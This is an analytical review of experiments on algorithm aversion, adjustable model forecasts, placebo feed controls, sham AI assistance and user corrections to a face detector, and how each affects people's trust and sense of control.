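When people could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Cutting the permitted change by 80%, from 10 percentiles to 2, had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the model. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points, but not one as large as the 21-point gap between no control and the 2-percentile limit.

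A limit of two percentiles leaves very little room for improvement. If the model puts a student at the 55th percentile and the participant correctly believes the answer is the 75th, they can submit 57, which reduces the error from 20 to 18. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction could cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and they would earn 20 cents under the payment rule either way. The adjustment would raise the bonus only if the model's average error on that person's 20 students was just above a payment threshold.

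Participants also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. They moved them by an average of 5.00 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.61 when it was 5, and 1.33 when it was 2. If participants had wanted to move a typical forecast by five percentiles, those with a limit of two should have reached it most of the time. They seem instead to have scaled their changes to the range they were given, using about half to two-thirds of it on average.

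### Choosing again after using the model

In real life, people discover an algorithm's errors by using it, so those who are willing to adopt it at first may not stay willing. In Study 3, 818 people recruited online made ten forecasts with an assigned method. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the rest could change them freely. After rating the process, they learned their average error and earnings, then chose a method for a second round of ten forecasts.

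People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the process than those who could not, whether or not their adjustments were limited. They were also slightly more confident that the process had performed well, but this difference was not statistically significant for either the limited or the unlimited group.

In the second round, everyone could choose to forecast alone, use the model unchanged, or use an adjustable version. More than 80% of each group used the model in some way, even though they had just seen how far off the forecasts were. Because everyone could choose an adjustable version this time, the result doesn't show how many would have given up on the model if the only alternative to forecasting alone had been to use it unchanged.

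People's willingness to give up control comes closest to showing greater trust in the algorithm itself. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. The people who had been able to make adjustments also rated the model's accuracy more highly relative to their own.

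This comparison has a serious confound, which Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the first round, the fixed-model group saw the model's forecasts but made none themselves, so they received no feedback about their own ability and may not have realised how hard the task was. The other participants had spent ten rounds trying to improve on the model and had seen the resulting error. They may have become less confident in themselves rather than more confident in the model, and either change would raise the model's rating relative to their own. The comparison would have been fairer if the fixed-model group had written down forecasts that didn't count, as participants did in Study 1, and then seen their errors.

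The second round also gives an error figure for each way of forecasting.

| Method used in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so some of these differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. The difference between limited adjustment and none could easily be due to chance. In the first round, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and the unchanged model did significantly better than free adjustment and very slightly better than limited adjustment. A limit therefore protected accuracy by keeping people near the model, but there is no good evidence that their small changes improved accuracy. This is also a weak test of trust because the stakes were tiny,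 with average bonuses in that round ranging from 18 to 19 cents.

### Replications with share prices and rental bikes

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) reports a German experiment that compared two points at which people might influence an algorithm. The researchers asked 157 students at a university of applied sciences to forecast a share price over ten periods. The price depended on four known factors and some random noise. The students could earn up to €1.20 per forecast and were told that a forecasting computer had previously earned at least €0.60 on seven out of ten forecasts. They then made a single choice between their own forecasts and the computer's to determine their pay.

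One group had to accept the computer's forecasts unchanged. Another could change the computer's output, moving each forecast by up to €5 (the average share price was €100). A third could change the computer's input by choosing, once at the start, which of four weights it would give to investor sentiment, one of the four factors. This choice did affect the calculation, but according to the instructions, sentiment affected the price less than the other factors did.

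In the group with no influence, 44% chose the computer, compared with 69% of those who could change the output and 58% of those who could change the input. Only the increase for output was statistically significant. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results, and that a general influence on the process isn't enough. Their data don't quite support so firm a contrast. With only 52 or 53 people in each group, a moderate effect of input could have gone undetected, and the difference between 69% and 58% could easily be due to chance (a standard test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.25).

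Students who relied on themselves missed the share price by €18.28 on average. Those who chose the computer missed by €13.40 if they had no influence, €13.52 if they could change the output, and €13.30 if they could change the input, so being able to make changes made almost no difference to their accuracy. But the two groups with some influence made smaller errors overall, about €15.15 compared with €16.18 for the group with none, because fewer of their members chose not to use the computer.

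Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) also compared these kinds of influence, using participants from two online platforms. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, but letting them change its input factors did not. Influence over both the process and the output worked no better than either alone. The study only partly confirmed the earlier finding that influence over the output reduces aversion, and it noted problems in reproducing that finding.

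*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) was a preregistered replication in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and participants learned that the model was off by 80 on average. Of those who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't.

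The same experiment tested whether understanding a model could replace control over it. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or wind speed, raised or lowered the prediction. The model added these effects together, so the graphs fully described how it worked. The model was chosen by 63.9% of the people who saw the graphs and 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

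This result doesn't show that transparency is useless. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The result does suggest that a brief explanation is a weaker inducement than permission to make changes.

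Average errors were 128 bikes when people were offered the fixed model, 110 when they could make limited adjustments, and 100 when they could see every prediction and change it freely. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Unlike in the student task, limiting adjustments did not appear to improve accuracy, perhaps because the limit of 50 bikes was so generous. All three groups did worse than the model would have done on its own.

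The choices in these experiments line up as follows.

| Experiment | Largest change allowed | Model's average error | Chose fixed model | Chose adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 percentiles | 17.5 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 10 percentiles | 17.5 percentiles | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 2 percentiles | 17.5 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
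| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | €13.40 | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bikes | about 80 bikes | 51% | 74% |

Outside Study 1, the option to adjust raised use of the model by 21 to 25 percentage points, a surprisingly narrow range given the different tasks, countries and models. The German and bike experiments support the claim that people prefer a model they can change. They don't test the more surprising claim that the size of the change hardly matters, because each used only one limit, which was more than a third of the model's average error. The evidence for that claim comes from Study 2, where the two-percentile limit was about a ninth of the model's average error, and from a supplementary experiment by the same team, in which people could replace a certain number of forecasts outright.

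### Is this illusory control?

Participants understood what the adjustment did. The instructions stated the limit, and participants in the original studies had to type out a sentence describing it. Within that limit, they had full control over changes to the forecast. If the limit was two percentiles and they moved a forecast from 55 to 57, the software submitted 57.

On average, limited adjustments left accuracy about the same, so people really could change the forecast but had little or no ability to reduce its error. That average may hide some skill. In the bike experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can spot and correct some of the model's mistakes. Some of the 67 were probably just lucky, since a few small changes will sometimes improve a forecast by chance.

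Control would be illusory only if people believed that their changes improved accuracy more than they actually did. The reports of these experiments don't mention asking participants about this directly. Researchers could easily do so by having participants predict, before they choose, the model's average error with and without their adjustments. In Study 2, participants limited to adjustments of two percentiles could reduce the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, so any who expected to reduce it to 12 would be wrong.

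The best indirect evidence is that limits of two and ten percentiles attracted people almost equally. If people valued the adjustment for its effect on accuracy and understood the arithmetic, the larger limit should have attracted more of them. They may have overestimated how much a two-percentile adjustment could help. But they may also have understood that it would do very little and still preferred having a say, which would involve no false belief. Someone who thought the model was good might even have welcomed a tight limit as protection against their own bad ideas.

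The model forecast better than its users in every experiment, so people who switched to it because they could adjust it were choosing the better forecaster. Many of them had been relying on it too little. These results also fit poorly with the worry that control makes people trust systems too much. But being able to adjust the model gave people no evidence that it was accurate, and the experiments don't rule out that the same option could attract people to a bad model.

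### Why a small adjustment matters to people

Being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use those made by another person. In another supplementary experiment, with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others the forecasts of an earlier participant with no special expertise. They described both sources as being off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised use of the algorithm's from 46% to 69% and use of the other person's from 21% to 41%, a similar increase. Since people were more reluctant to use the human's forecasts than the algorithm's, the option to adjust can't work only by overcoming a dislike of machines. It may overcome a general reluctance to commit in advance to someone else's judgment.

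One explanation is that people hope to correct errors. This was the original reasoning behind the studies, and it fits how people compare themselves with models. In the 2015 experiments that involved forecasts about business students, participants rated humans as better than the model at noticing exceptions and finding underappreciated candidates. People who expect to notice exceptions will want to be able to intervene. The explanation also fits the apparent advantage of letting people influence the output, because changing a forecast lets them fix the case in front of them, while changing a weight in the formula does not.

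However, the hope of correcting errors doesn't easily explain people's choices when the size of their adjustments is limited. People should most want to fix large mistakes, and a change of two percentiles can't fix them. In Study 1, people who could replace ten forecasts entirely could correct ten large mistakes, while those limited to changes of ten percentiles couldn't fully correct any mistake of that size. Yet the two arrangements were about equally popular.

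Bohlen and colleagues also mention psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. A forecast that a person has edited is partly their work, so they may mind its errors less or be prouder of its successes. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, which hints at this effect. The comparison was between separate experiments, however, and the researchers treat it with caution.

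A feeling of ownership can't fully explain the results of Studies 1 and 2. Participants chose the model before they had edited anything, so they would have had to anticipate the feeling. If ownership mattered, helping to set up an algorithm should also make people keener to use it, but the evidence is mixed. In Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments, choosing the training algorithm had this effect but adjusting the input factors didn't. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting forecasters choose and configure a model can increase their satisfaction and reduce later adjustments, but none of these studies measured ownership itself.

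Dietvorst and colleagues prefer the explanation that people want some control over the outcome, rather than more control. This accounts for the sharp rise between no adjustment and a tiny one, and for the lack of any further rise after that. It also agrees with reviews of algorithm aversion, such as Sunstein and Gaffe's, which lists a desire for agency among the causes and gives the example of people who find their own way instead of following a navigation app. If people value deciding for themselves, they may be willing to give up some accuracy to do so, and such choices are not always errors.

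This account is weak because it comes close to restating the result it is meant to explain. Researchers inferred the desire for control from the fact that people chose adjustable models, and didn't report asking participants how much control they felt they had. Ratings of felt control would independently support the account if they rose as much when adjustments were limited to two percentiles as when they were limited to ten, and if the people whose ratings rose most were also the most likely to choose the model. The account would still need to explain why influence over inputs seems to matter less, since that is also a form of control.

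Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help to separate these explanations. They did not deceive their own participants, but they recommend that future researchers try giving users only the illusion of control over the algorithm's process, because this might reduce aversion without letting users make the forecasts worse. If a setting that does nothing attracted as many people as one that works, the effect would not require actual corrections. The researchers would also need to ask participants what they thought the setting did, because people who believe it works may still hope to correct errors.

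## Social media experiments with controls that do not work

Before Gubaydullina and colleagues proposed testing a setting that does nothing, other researchers had tried something similar with social media feeds. They mainly asked people whether they liked what they saw, whereas researchers in the forecasting studies recorded whether people chose to use a model.

Social media feeds are well suited to testing placebo controls because users can rarely check whether the settings work. Posts have no correct order, whereas a forecast eventually turns out to be right or wrong. Hsu and colleagues note that platforms seldom explain exactly what their settings do, and that many settings have vague or delayed effects. Someone who clicks "See fewer posts like this" might have to count similar posts for weeks to tell whether anything had changed.

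### The 2018 studies

*The Illusion of Control* reports two paired studies of an experimental feed, one with interviews and one online. Vaccaro and colleagues gave participants some controls that worked and others that behaved randomly, to learn how people use controls whose effects are hard to verify.

The participants were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) of Twitter users, and each tried more than one version of the feed. The slider was labelled "Popularity", with no further explanation, and was always switched on. The feed showed ten posts at a time.

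The placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no setting. Vaccaro later gave this figure to Hsu and colleagues in a personal communication. On a typical scale of this kind, one point is the difference between neutral and slightly satisfied. Participants were also more satisfied with a working control than with none.

Participants may have enjoyed the placebo slider without being fooled into thinking it showed them better posts. Popular posts aren't necessarily the ones a person wants to read. If participants cared little about popularity, a working slider had no great advantage over a random one, and they could have enjoyed both for another reason, such as seeing a greater variety of posts.

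When the feed did not match their expectations, participants in the studies often took responsibility themselves, whether the control worked or was random. Hsu and colleagues report that participants also easily explained how unexpected posts fulfilled the slider's purpose.

Suppose someone moves the slider to its "most popular" setting and sees a post with four likes. They could decide that the slider is broken, that they misunderstood the label, or that four likes is a lot for that author. Blaming themselves is reasonable if the slider works. But they can't tell whether it does, and if they explain away every surprise, they will never find out.

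Self-blame could also protect a system's reputation. In the forecasting experiments, people lost confidence in a model after watching it make mistakes. People can blame themselves for the mistakes of a system they can adjust, so it might keep trust that a fixed system would lose. The 2018 studies didn't test this, since they measured satisfaction with the feed and not trust in its accuracy. Researchers could test it by showing two groups the same errors, giving only one group a slider, and asking both how accurate they think the system is.

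Vaccaro and colleagues also studied how people controlled their feeds on real platforms. Using the existing settings had little effect on satisfaction. People often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they did not want. In the dissertation that followed, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) concluded that existing controls do not seem to meet users' needs.

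Two differences may explain why this does not match the laboratory result. The experimental slider changed the feed immediately, while many real settings act slowly or show no result at all. The control heuristic implies that a slow setting may feel useless even if it works. People on real platforms also decide for themselves whether to use a setting, and those who dislike their feeds may be the most likely to try. That would hide any benefit, because the people using the settings would have been less satisfied to begin with.

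### Repeating the experiment with a national sample

Three members of the 2018 team, including Vaccaro, worked with Hsu and Koshy on the follow-up. They suspected that the slider might have pleased people for reasons other than a placebo effect. Earlier research on games had a similar problem. In one experiment, power-ups that did nothing made players feel more immersed. Players may have believed that the power-ups made them stronger, but they may have just enjoyed collecting flashy objects.

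Hsu and colleagues ran their main experiment in spring 2023 as part of a longer online survey. They used a panel of US households that the research organisation NORC recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Such a panel is a better basis for generalising than a group of volunteers, but only 14.5% of the people invited completed the survey, and the team included only people using a laptop or desktop computer.

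Of the 1,464 people who completed the survey, the researchers removed 203 who had used an older version of the slider and another 459 whose answers looked unreliable, for instance because they had failed several attention checks or said they remembered a setting they could not have seen. They also set aside 40 people who had browsed their own Twitter feeds, leaving 762. These exclusions made the final group less representative than the term "probability sample" suggests.

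These 762 participants had 60 seconds to browse a feed built from up to six topics of their choice, such as sports, news or cute photos, and could keep scrolling to load more posts. The server meant to refresh the posts every day crashed six days into the study, and nobody noticed until the study was over. About 90% of participants therefore saw posts from the same pool, some of them weeks old. The crash affected every condition, so it shouldn't have favoured any of them, but it may have made the feed duller.

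The researchers added a switch labelled "Filter by popularity" to the slider. The switch was off at first, and until a participant turned it on or moved the slider, the newest posts appeared first, just as they did for people with no setting. This let the researchers separate the effect of having a slider from the effect of filtering the feed.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. In one, the only control was a button labelled "Swap first two threads", which swapped the top two items and did nothing else.

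| Condition | Participants | Share who used the control |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, newest posts first | 66 | – |
| No setting, posts in random order | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 32% |
| Placebo popularity slider | 226 | 28% |
| Swap button | 150 | 29% |

Average satisfaction was similar in all five. The largest gap was between the working slider and the randomly ordered feed with no setting. Hsu and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% probability that the true gain is below 0.45. This estimate seems to be for the largest gap, so the placebo slider's own effect was probably smaller. Even a gain of 0.13 points would be only about an eighth of the 2018 gain.

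Only 32% of the people given the working slider used it. If a slider pleases only those who use it, the average for everyone who had one will understate its effect on users. Dividing the average gain of 0.13 points by 32% gives about 0.4 points per user, and dividing the upper limit of 0.45 gives about 1.4. The main experiment therefore shows that offering a slider did little for the average person, but it can't rule out a gain of a full point among those who used it.

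Few people touched the slider, perhaps because the feed was not their own and they had only a minute. Hsu (2024), in *Building better settings for online content curation*, also found that users do not want direct control over everything. In earlier research on Facebook, people who took a guided tour of the settings left most of them unchanged but still appreciated learning about them.

### Follow-up experiments with Twitter users

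The researchers then made the study more like the original, in case their changes had weakened the effect. In July 2023 they recruited people who used Twitter at least once a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants browsed their own feeds.

One follow-up compared three groups, with 74 participants in total. The first group had no setting, the second had the working slider, and the third had a vaguer slider that was labelled only "Popularity" and was always on, as in 2018. In the other follow-up, 29 participants each tried the feed with no setting, with the working slider and with the placebo slider, in varying order.

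The team combined these results with those of main-experiment participants who had used their own feeds, which left 123 people and 177 browsing sessions after exclusions. Participants were much keener to adjust their own feeds, and used the slider in 60% to 67% of the sessions that had one.

People with the working slider still gave about the same satisfaction ratings on average as people with no setting, and the researchers put the largest plausible gain at 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Because 64% used the slider in these sessions, that limit works out to roughly 0.7 points for each person who used it. Low use is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference from 2018.

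The order in which people tried the versions didn't explain it either. When everyone tries both, people who have just used a slider might rate a plain feed lower by comparison, which would exaggerate the slider's benefit. The researchers found almost no sign of this.

However, these follow-ups were small. Only 24 sessions used the vague slider, and the evidence from people who tried every version came from only 27 participants. The statistical model also assumed from the start that large effects were unlikely. In a small study, this assumption can noticeably pull the estimate towards zero, though it matters little when there is plenty of data.

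### Four explanations for a placebo effect

Hsu and colleagues designed their conditions to distinguish four reasons why a placebo slider might make people more satisfied. Each reason led to a different prediction about who would benefit.

The explanation based on expectations is closest to the usual account of placebo effects in medicine. People who expect a slider to improve their feed are more likely to use it. They then feel that they have improved the feed, perhaps because they notice posts that fit their expectations and overlook the rest.

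The clicking explanation assumes that people have learned to associate on-screen controls with good results, as Pavlov's dogs associated a sound with food. Pressing a button that visibly changes something would then be satisfying even if the person didn't believe they had controlled anything important. The swap button was included to test this explanation.

The researchers' third explanation, which they called "sovereignty", is that people value being able to take control, whether or not they do so. If so, people who have a slider but don't use it should also be more satisfied than people who have none.

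The randomness explanation is that shuffling a feed may improve it by bringing up more varied or surprising posts than showing the newest first. In that case, the slider's benefit would come from the shuffling rather than a placebo effect, and a shuffled feed with no slider should be just as satisfying.

The table shows the probability, according to the researchers' model, that each predicted effect raised the odds of a high rating by more than 10% in the main experiment. The researchers treated smaller effects as negligible.

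| Explanation | Prediction tested | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Using the placebo slider raises felt control | 92% |
| Expectations | Using the working slider raises felt control | 85% |
| Clicking | Using the swap button raises satisfaction | 25% |
| Sovereignty | Having a slider raises felt control, even without using it | 9% |
| Randomness | A random order raises satisfaction | 11% |

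People who felt more in control were clearly more satisfied. After the researchers accounted for felt control, using a slider had no further effect on satisfaction, as the expectations explanation predicts. The follow-up experiments showed the same general pattern. Hsu describes the research as showing that users' expectations of a setting increased their satisfaction with a feed.

That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers never measured expectations. They had a good reason not to, since asking people what they expect can make them think about it and so strengthen the effect. Without that measurement, the evidence comes from comparing people who used a slider with people who did not.

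The researchers randomly assigned who got a slider, but participants chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more interested in the feed, or more inclined to give generous ratings. Under the expectations explanation, users and non-users would also differ in their hopes for the feed, because people with higher hopes would be more likely to use the slider. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for how familiar participants were with social media, how good the feed was likely to seem beforehand, and how far people generally feel in charge of their lives, which helps but can't account for differences that nobody measured.

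Participants rated their control and satisfaction only after browsing, so it is also unclear whether feeling in control made them enjoy the feed or enjoying the feed made them feel that they had controlled it well. Alloy and Abramson's students made the latter kind of error when they believed that they had turned on a light that they wanted to see.

The effect on felt control was also small. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The range of plausible effects included zero for both the placebo slider and the working one.

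Answers to the two statements measuring felt control correlated only weakly, which adds to the doubt. In the follow-ups, people who had a slider but did not use it felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the two groups with sliders may have understood the questions differently. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had.

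The non-users may have been describing perceived control, while the users may have been describing their sense of agency. If only a sense of agency makes people more satisfied, a platform would gain little by adding settings that nobody uses. A better questionnaire would ask about the two separately, and would ask whether people thought they had controlled the popularity of the posts or only which posts appeared.

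The evidence against the other explanations varies in strength. The test of randomness was fair because the researchers assigned the random order themselves, but they compared two groups of only 66 people, so they could have missed a small benefit. The swap button is a less convincing test of clicking, because moving one item down one place may be too trivial to please anyone, whereas a bigger visible change might. The researchers also accept that clicking might satisfy people only when they expect the control to be useful, which would combine two of the explanations.

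A stronger test of expectations would change them deliberately. Hsu and colleagues suggest altering people's opinions of popular posts before showing them the slider. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that widely liked posts tend to be more informative, and tell the other half that such posts tend to be shallow. If expectations matter, the first half should be more pleased with the same placebo slider. Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen group to move the slider, so that keen participants don't select themselves.

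If the expectations explanation is right, trust may partly cause the placebo effect. Hsu and colleagues note that settings should raise satisfaction more when users strongly trust the platform and its settings. A distrusted platform would then get less benefit from the same slider. Distrust might even produce a "nocebo" effect, in which low expectations make a setting seem worse than it is. For instance, some users believe they will keep seeing personalised ads after turning them off.

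### Why the first effect was larger

Hsu and colleagues think the number of visible posts may explain the difference. In 2018, participants saw ten posts at a time and could see new ones only by moving the slider. In the later experiments, everyone could also get new posts by scrolling, so the slider added much less.

If this is right, calling the 2018 slider a placebo is misleading. It didn't sort posts by popularity, but it did work as a button for seeing more posts. People could have been more satisfied with a feed that had this button because it was more useful, not because they were under an illusion.

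This fits the 2018 result that working and random sliders both increased satisfaction, since both gave access to more posts. It would also explain why the vague slider did not reproduce the original gain, even though it had the original label and was always on, since participants could still scroll. But nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experiment could show everyone ten posts at a time and compare a shuffling slider labelled "Popularity" with an identical one labelled "Show different posts". If people liked both equally, the new posts would be responsible, but if they preferred the "Popularity" slider, the false label would be contributing too.

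Other differences may have contributed. Participants in the main experiment browsed posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The follow-ups corrected this but still limited browsing to 60 seconds. People's attitudes to Twitter and its settings may also have changed between the two studies, which would matter if expectations drive the effect.

The 2025 paper has the more informative design because it includes a randomly ordered feed without a slider, separates having a setting from using it, and reports the uncertainty of its estimates. It is therefore better to assume that placebo settings have a small effect on satisfaction than to expect the one-point gain, at least when people can already browse freely. For feeds that show only a few items at a time, the original result may still be a good guide to how much people will like a slider, but not to how easily it deceives them.

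Neither paper measured whether people trusted the feed to be accurate, though other people's summaries can obscure this. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) write in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* that the 2018 controls "increase feelings of control and trust in a system", but elsewhere in the paper they correctly describe the result as an increase in satisfaction.

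Trusting a popularity slider would mean believing that the posts at its popular end are the popular ones. A person can enjoy those posts without having any view on how popular they are. Researchers could measure this trust by hiding the like counts and asking participants to estimate them, or to bet on which of two posts had more likes. The answers would matter most for people who use a feed to find out what others think. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility that someone might be pleased with a placebo slider because they wrongly believe it has taught them what is popular.

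### Sham AI assistance

Experiments with sham AI systems come closer to measuring trust, because participants report how well they expect to perform with the system's help. In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, 369 people solved word puzzles online. The researchers told one third that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to improve their performance, another third that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no help. The difficulty did not actually adapt for any of the three groups.

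Participants who believed they had help expected to do better, whichever kind of help they had been told about. But their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of the group without help. In a second experiment, 100 participants each solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance as better when they thought the AI was helping, but again the difference in error rates was not significant.

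People who expected to do well tended to solve more puzzles, but their optimism may not have helped them, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect success. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and it indicates that the descriptions changed people's beliefs more than their performance.

This is a clearer case of unwarranted belief than the feed experiments provide. The AI did not exist, so any confidence in its help was misplaced, and doing the task did not fully correct it. The experiment still does not measure reliance, because participants received no advice to accept or reject.

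Telling people that an AI is unreliable may not remove the effect. Hsu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kloft, Welsch, Kosch and Villa in which people thought they performed better with a sham AI even when it was described negatively. Perhaps people already thought so highly of AI that a short warning did little to change their opinion. If so, a disclaimer beside an AI tool may correct users' expectations less than its designers hope.

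Participants in these experiments had no setting to adjust, so a false description can raise expectations without any feeling of control. This makes placebo controls harder to interpret, because a slider's label is also a description. A slider marked "Popularity" gives the user something to move, but it also implies that the software can identify popular posts. An experiment could separate the effect of the control from that of the description by giving one group the slider and telling another group that the software had already filtered their feed by popularity. If both groups were equally pleased with the same random posts, the control itself would have added nothing to their satisfaction.

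People have also trusted sham systems that gave them no controls. In work by Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) that Hsu and colleagues cite, people judged a meter that supposedly detected the emotion in their writing to be accurate, even though it worked at random. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of the true ones. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as those who saw a low one. The results concern stated trust and reliance respectively. They show that people can believe and act on meaningless output, but not that a slider would make them more likely to do so.

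Researchers could easily mistake such effects for real improvements. If they tell participants that a new system uses AI and then find that people prefer it to an older one, the description may account for some of the preference. Medical trials control for this by comparing a drug with an inert pill. In a search of the literature on human-computer interaction, Kosch and colleagues found 27 papers that discussed or studied placebo effects. Only four of them compared a working system with a sham version. Studies of adjustable AI would also benefit from comparing a working setting with a placebo setting.

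### Autoplay and the sense of agency

The design of a working interface may also affect how much control people feel they have. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) examines how the design of the TikTok feed shapes users' sense of agency. Autoplay, which starts each video without waiting for the user, is one feature that could affect it.

If users had to press play instead, they would decide when each video started, so any stronger sense of agency over that would be accurate. But they would have no more influence over which videos TikTok recommends. Their sense of control would be illusory if they took the button to mean that they were choosing what the algorithm showed them.

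## Experiments in which users correct or appeal a system's decisions

A feed slider lets people tell a system what they want, while other controls let them tell it that it got something wrong, for example by fixing a label, redrawing a box on an image or contesting the removal of a post. In the main experiments on corrections and appeals, people who corrected or appealed decisions trusted the system no more than people who didn't, and in one experiment they trusted it less. This happened even though a correction might seem to offer more control than a slider, because it can affect later decisions as well as the current one.

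### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 online workers to review software that supposedly used AI to draw boxes around human faces in photographs. ("Human-in-the-loop" means that people's corrections feed back into the software.) The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand, deliberately missing some faces and boxing some things that weren't faces. Each participant reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs, and 18 of the 90 contained an error.

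About half the participants could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. The correction tool changed the boxes on the screen, but nobody's corrections or answers affected the later photographs, so the tool was partly a placebo control.

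The researchers also varied how the system's accuracy changed over the three rounds. It rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The researchers expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it didn't. Earlier research on human teams had found that people trusted a leader more for considering their input and less for ignoring it.

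After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage. At the end, they rated how much they agreed that the system performed reliably, that its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. Together, these three ratings measured stated trust, though the last is more about understanding the system than trusting it. The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants made no decisions with the system's help.

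People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate (F(1, 147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1, 147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). The second result implies a moderate gap in trust of about 0.45 standard deviations. The effect did not depend on whether the system had improved.

Participants noticed the changes in accuracy, and those who saw the system improve rated its progress much more highly than those who saw it stay the same or get worse. Among the people making corrections, those who saw improvement were 0.73 standard deviations more convinced that the system was using their input correctly than those who saw constant accuracy. This is illusory control, because the researchers had scripted the improvement in advance. But it did not come with the extra trust they had expected.

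Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors draws attention to them and makes them easier to remember. Suppose it takes three seconds to judge a photograph and another 12 to fix a bad one. In a round with 24 good photographs and six bad ones, someone who only judges them spends 20% of the time on errors, compared with 56% for someone who also fixes the bad ones. If people judge accuracy partly by the share of time they spend on errors, the second person will think the system is worse, although both saw the same photographs. The researchers add that people may simply have resented the extra work.

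According to the researchers, people who made corrections underestimated the system's accuracy, so they lost trust that was warranted. Undertrust can matter as much as overtrust. The 2020 paper cites train operators who disabled automatic alarms because they distrusted them, and accidents then increased.

However, only one group fixed the boxes, believed the system was learning and sat through two waits, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these differences lowered trust.

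### Separating corrections from the promise of learning

Six years later, the same team reported three experiments on this question in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). In all three, the researchers faked the systems' learning so that feedback could not improve them. People in some earlier studies had preferred a system that accepted their feedback, but possibly because the feedback had made it better.

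The first experiment used the face detector again, with a constant accuracy of 80%. Its 107 participants either corrected the boxes or only marked the result for each photograph as right or wrong. Within each group, some believed the system was learning from their answers, while others believed the researchers were saving the answers for quality control. For two of the four combinations, the researchers reused data from 2020.

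| | Told the system was learning | Told the answers were for quality control |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the boxes | Data from 2020 | New data |
| Marked right or wrong | New data | Data from 2020 |

Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. The groups' estimates of its accuracy were almost identical (F(1, 103) = 0.17, p = 0.676). But participants may not have been fully convinced, and a more convincing story might have had more effect. When the researchers asked those who had been told this whether the system used their feedback correctly, the average answer was 4.71 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The standard deviation was 1.56, so many people must have been neutral or doubtful.

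The results for corrections are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That was true in 2020, but in the 2026 analysis people who corrected boxes did not trust the system significantly less than people who only marked photographs. They estimated its accuracy to be lower, but the paper reports this difference as not significant (p = 0.050, although the reported F statistic of 3.71 corresponds to about p = 0.057). The one significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, and this result was barely significant (F(1, 103) = 3.95, p < 0.050).

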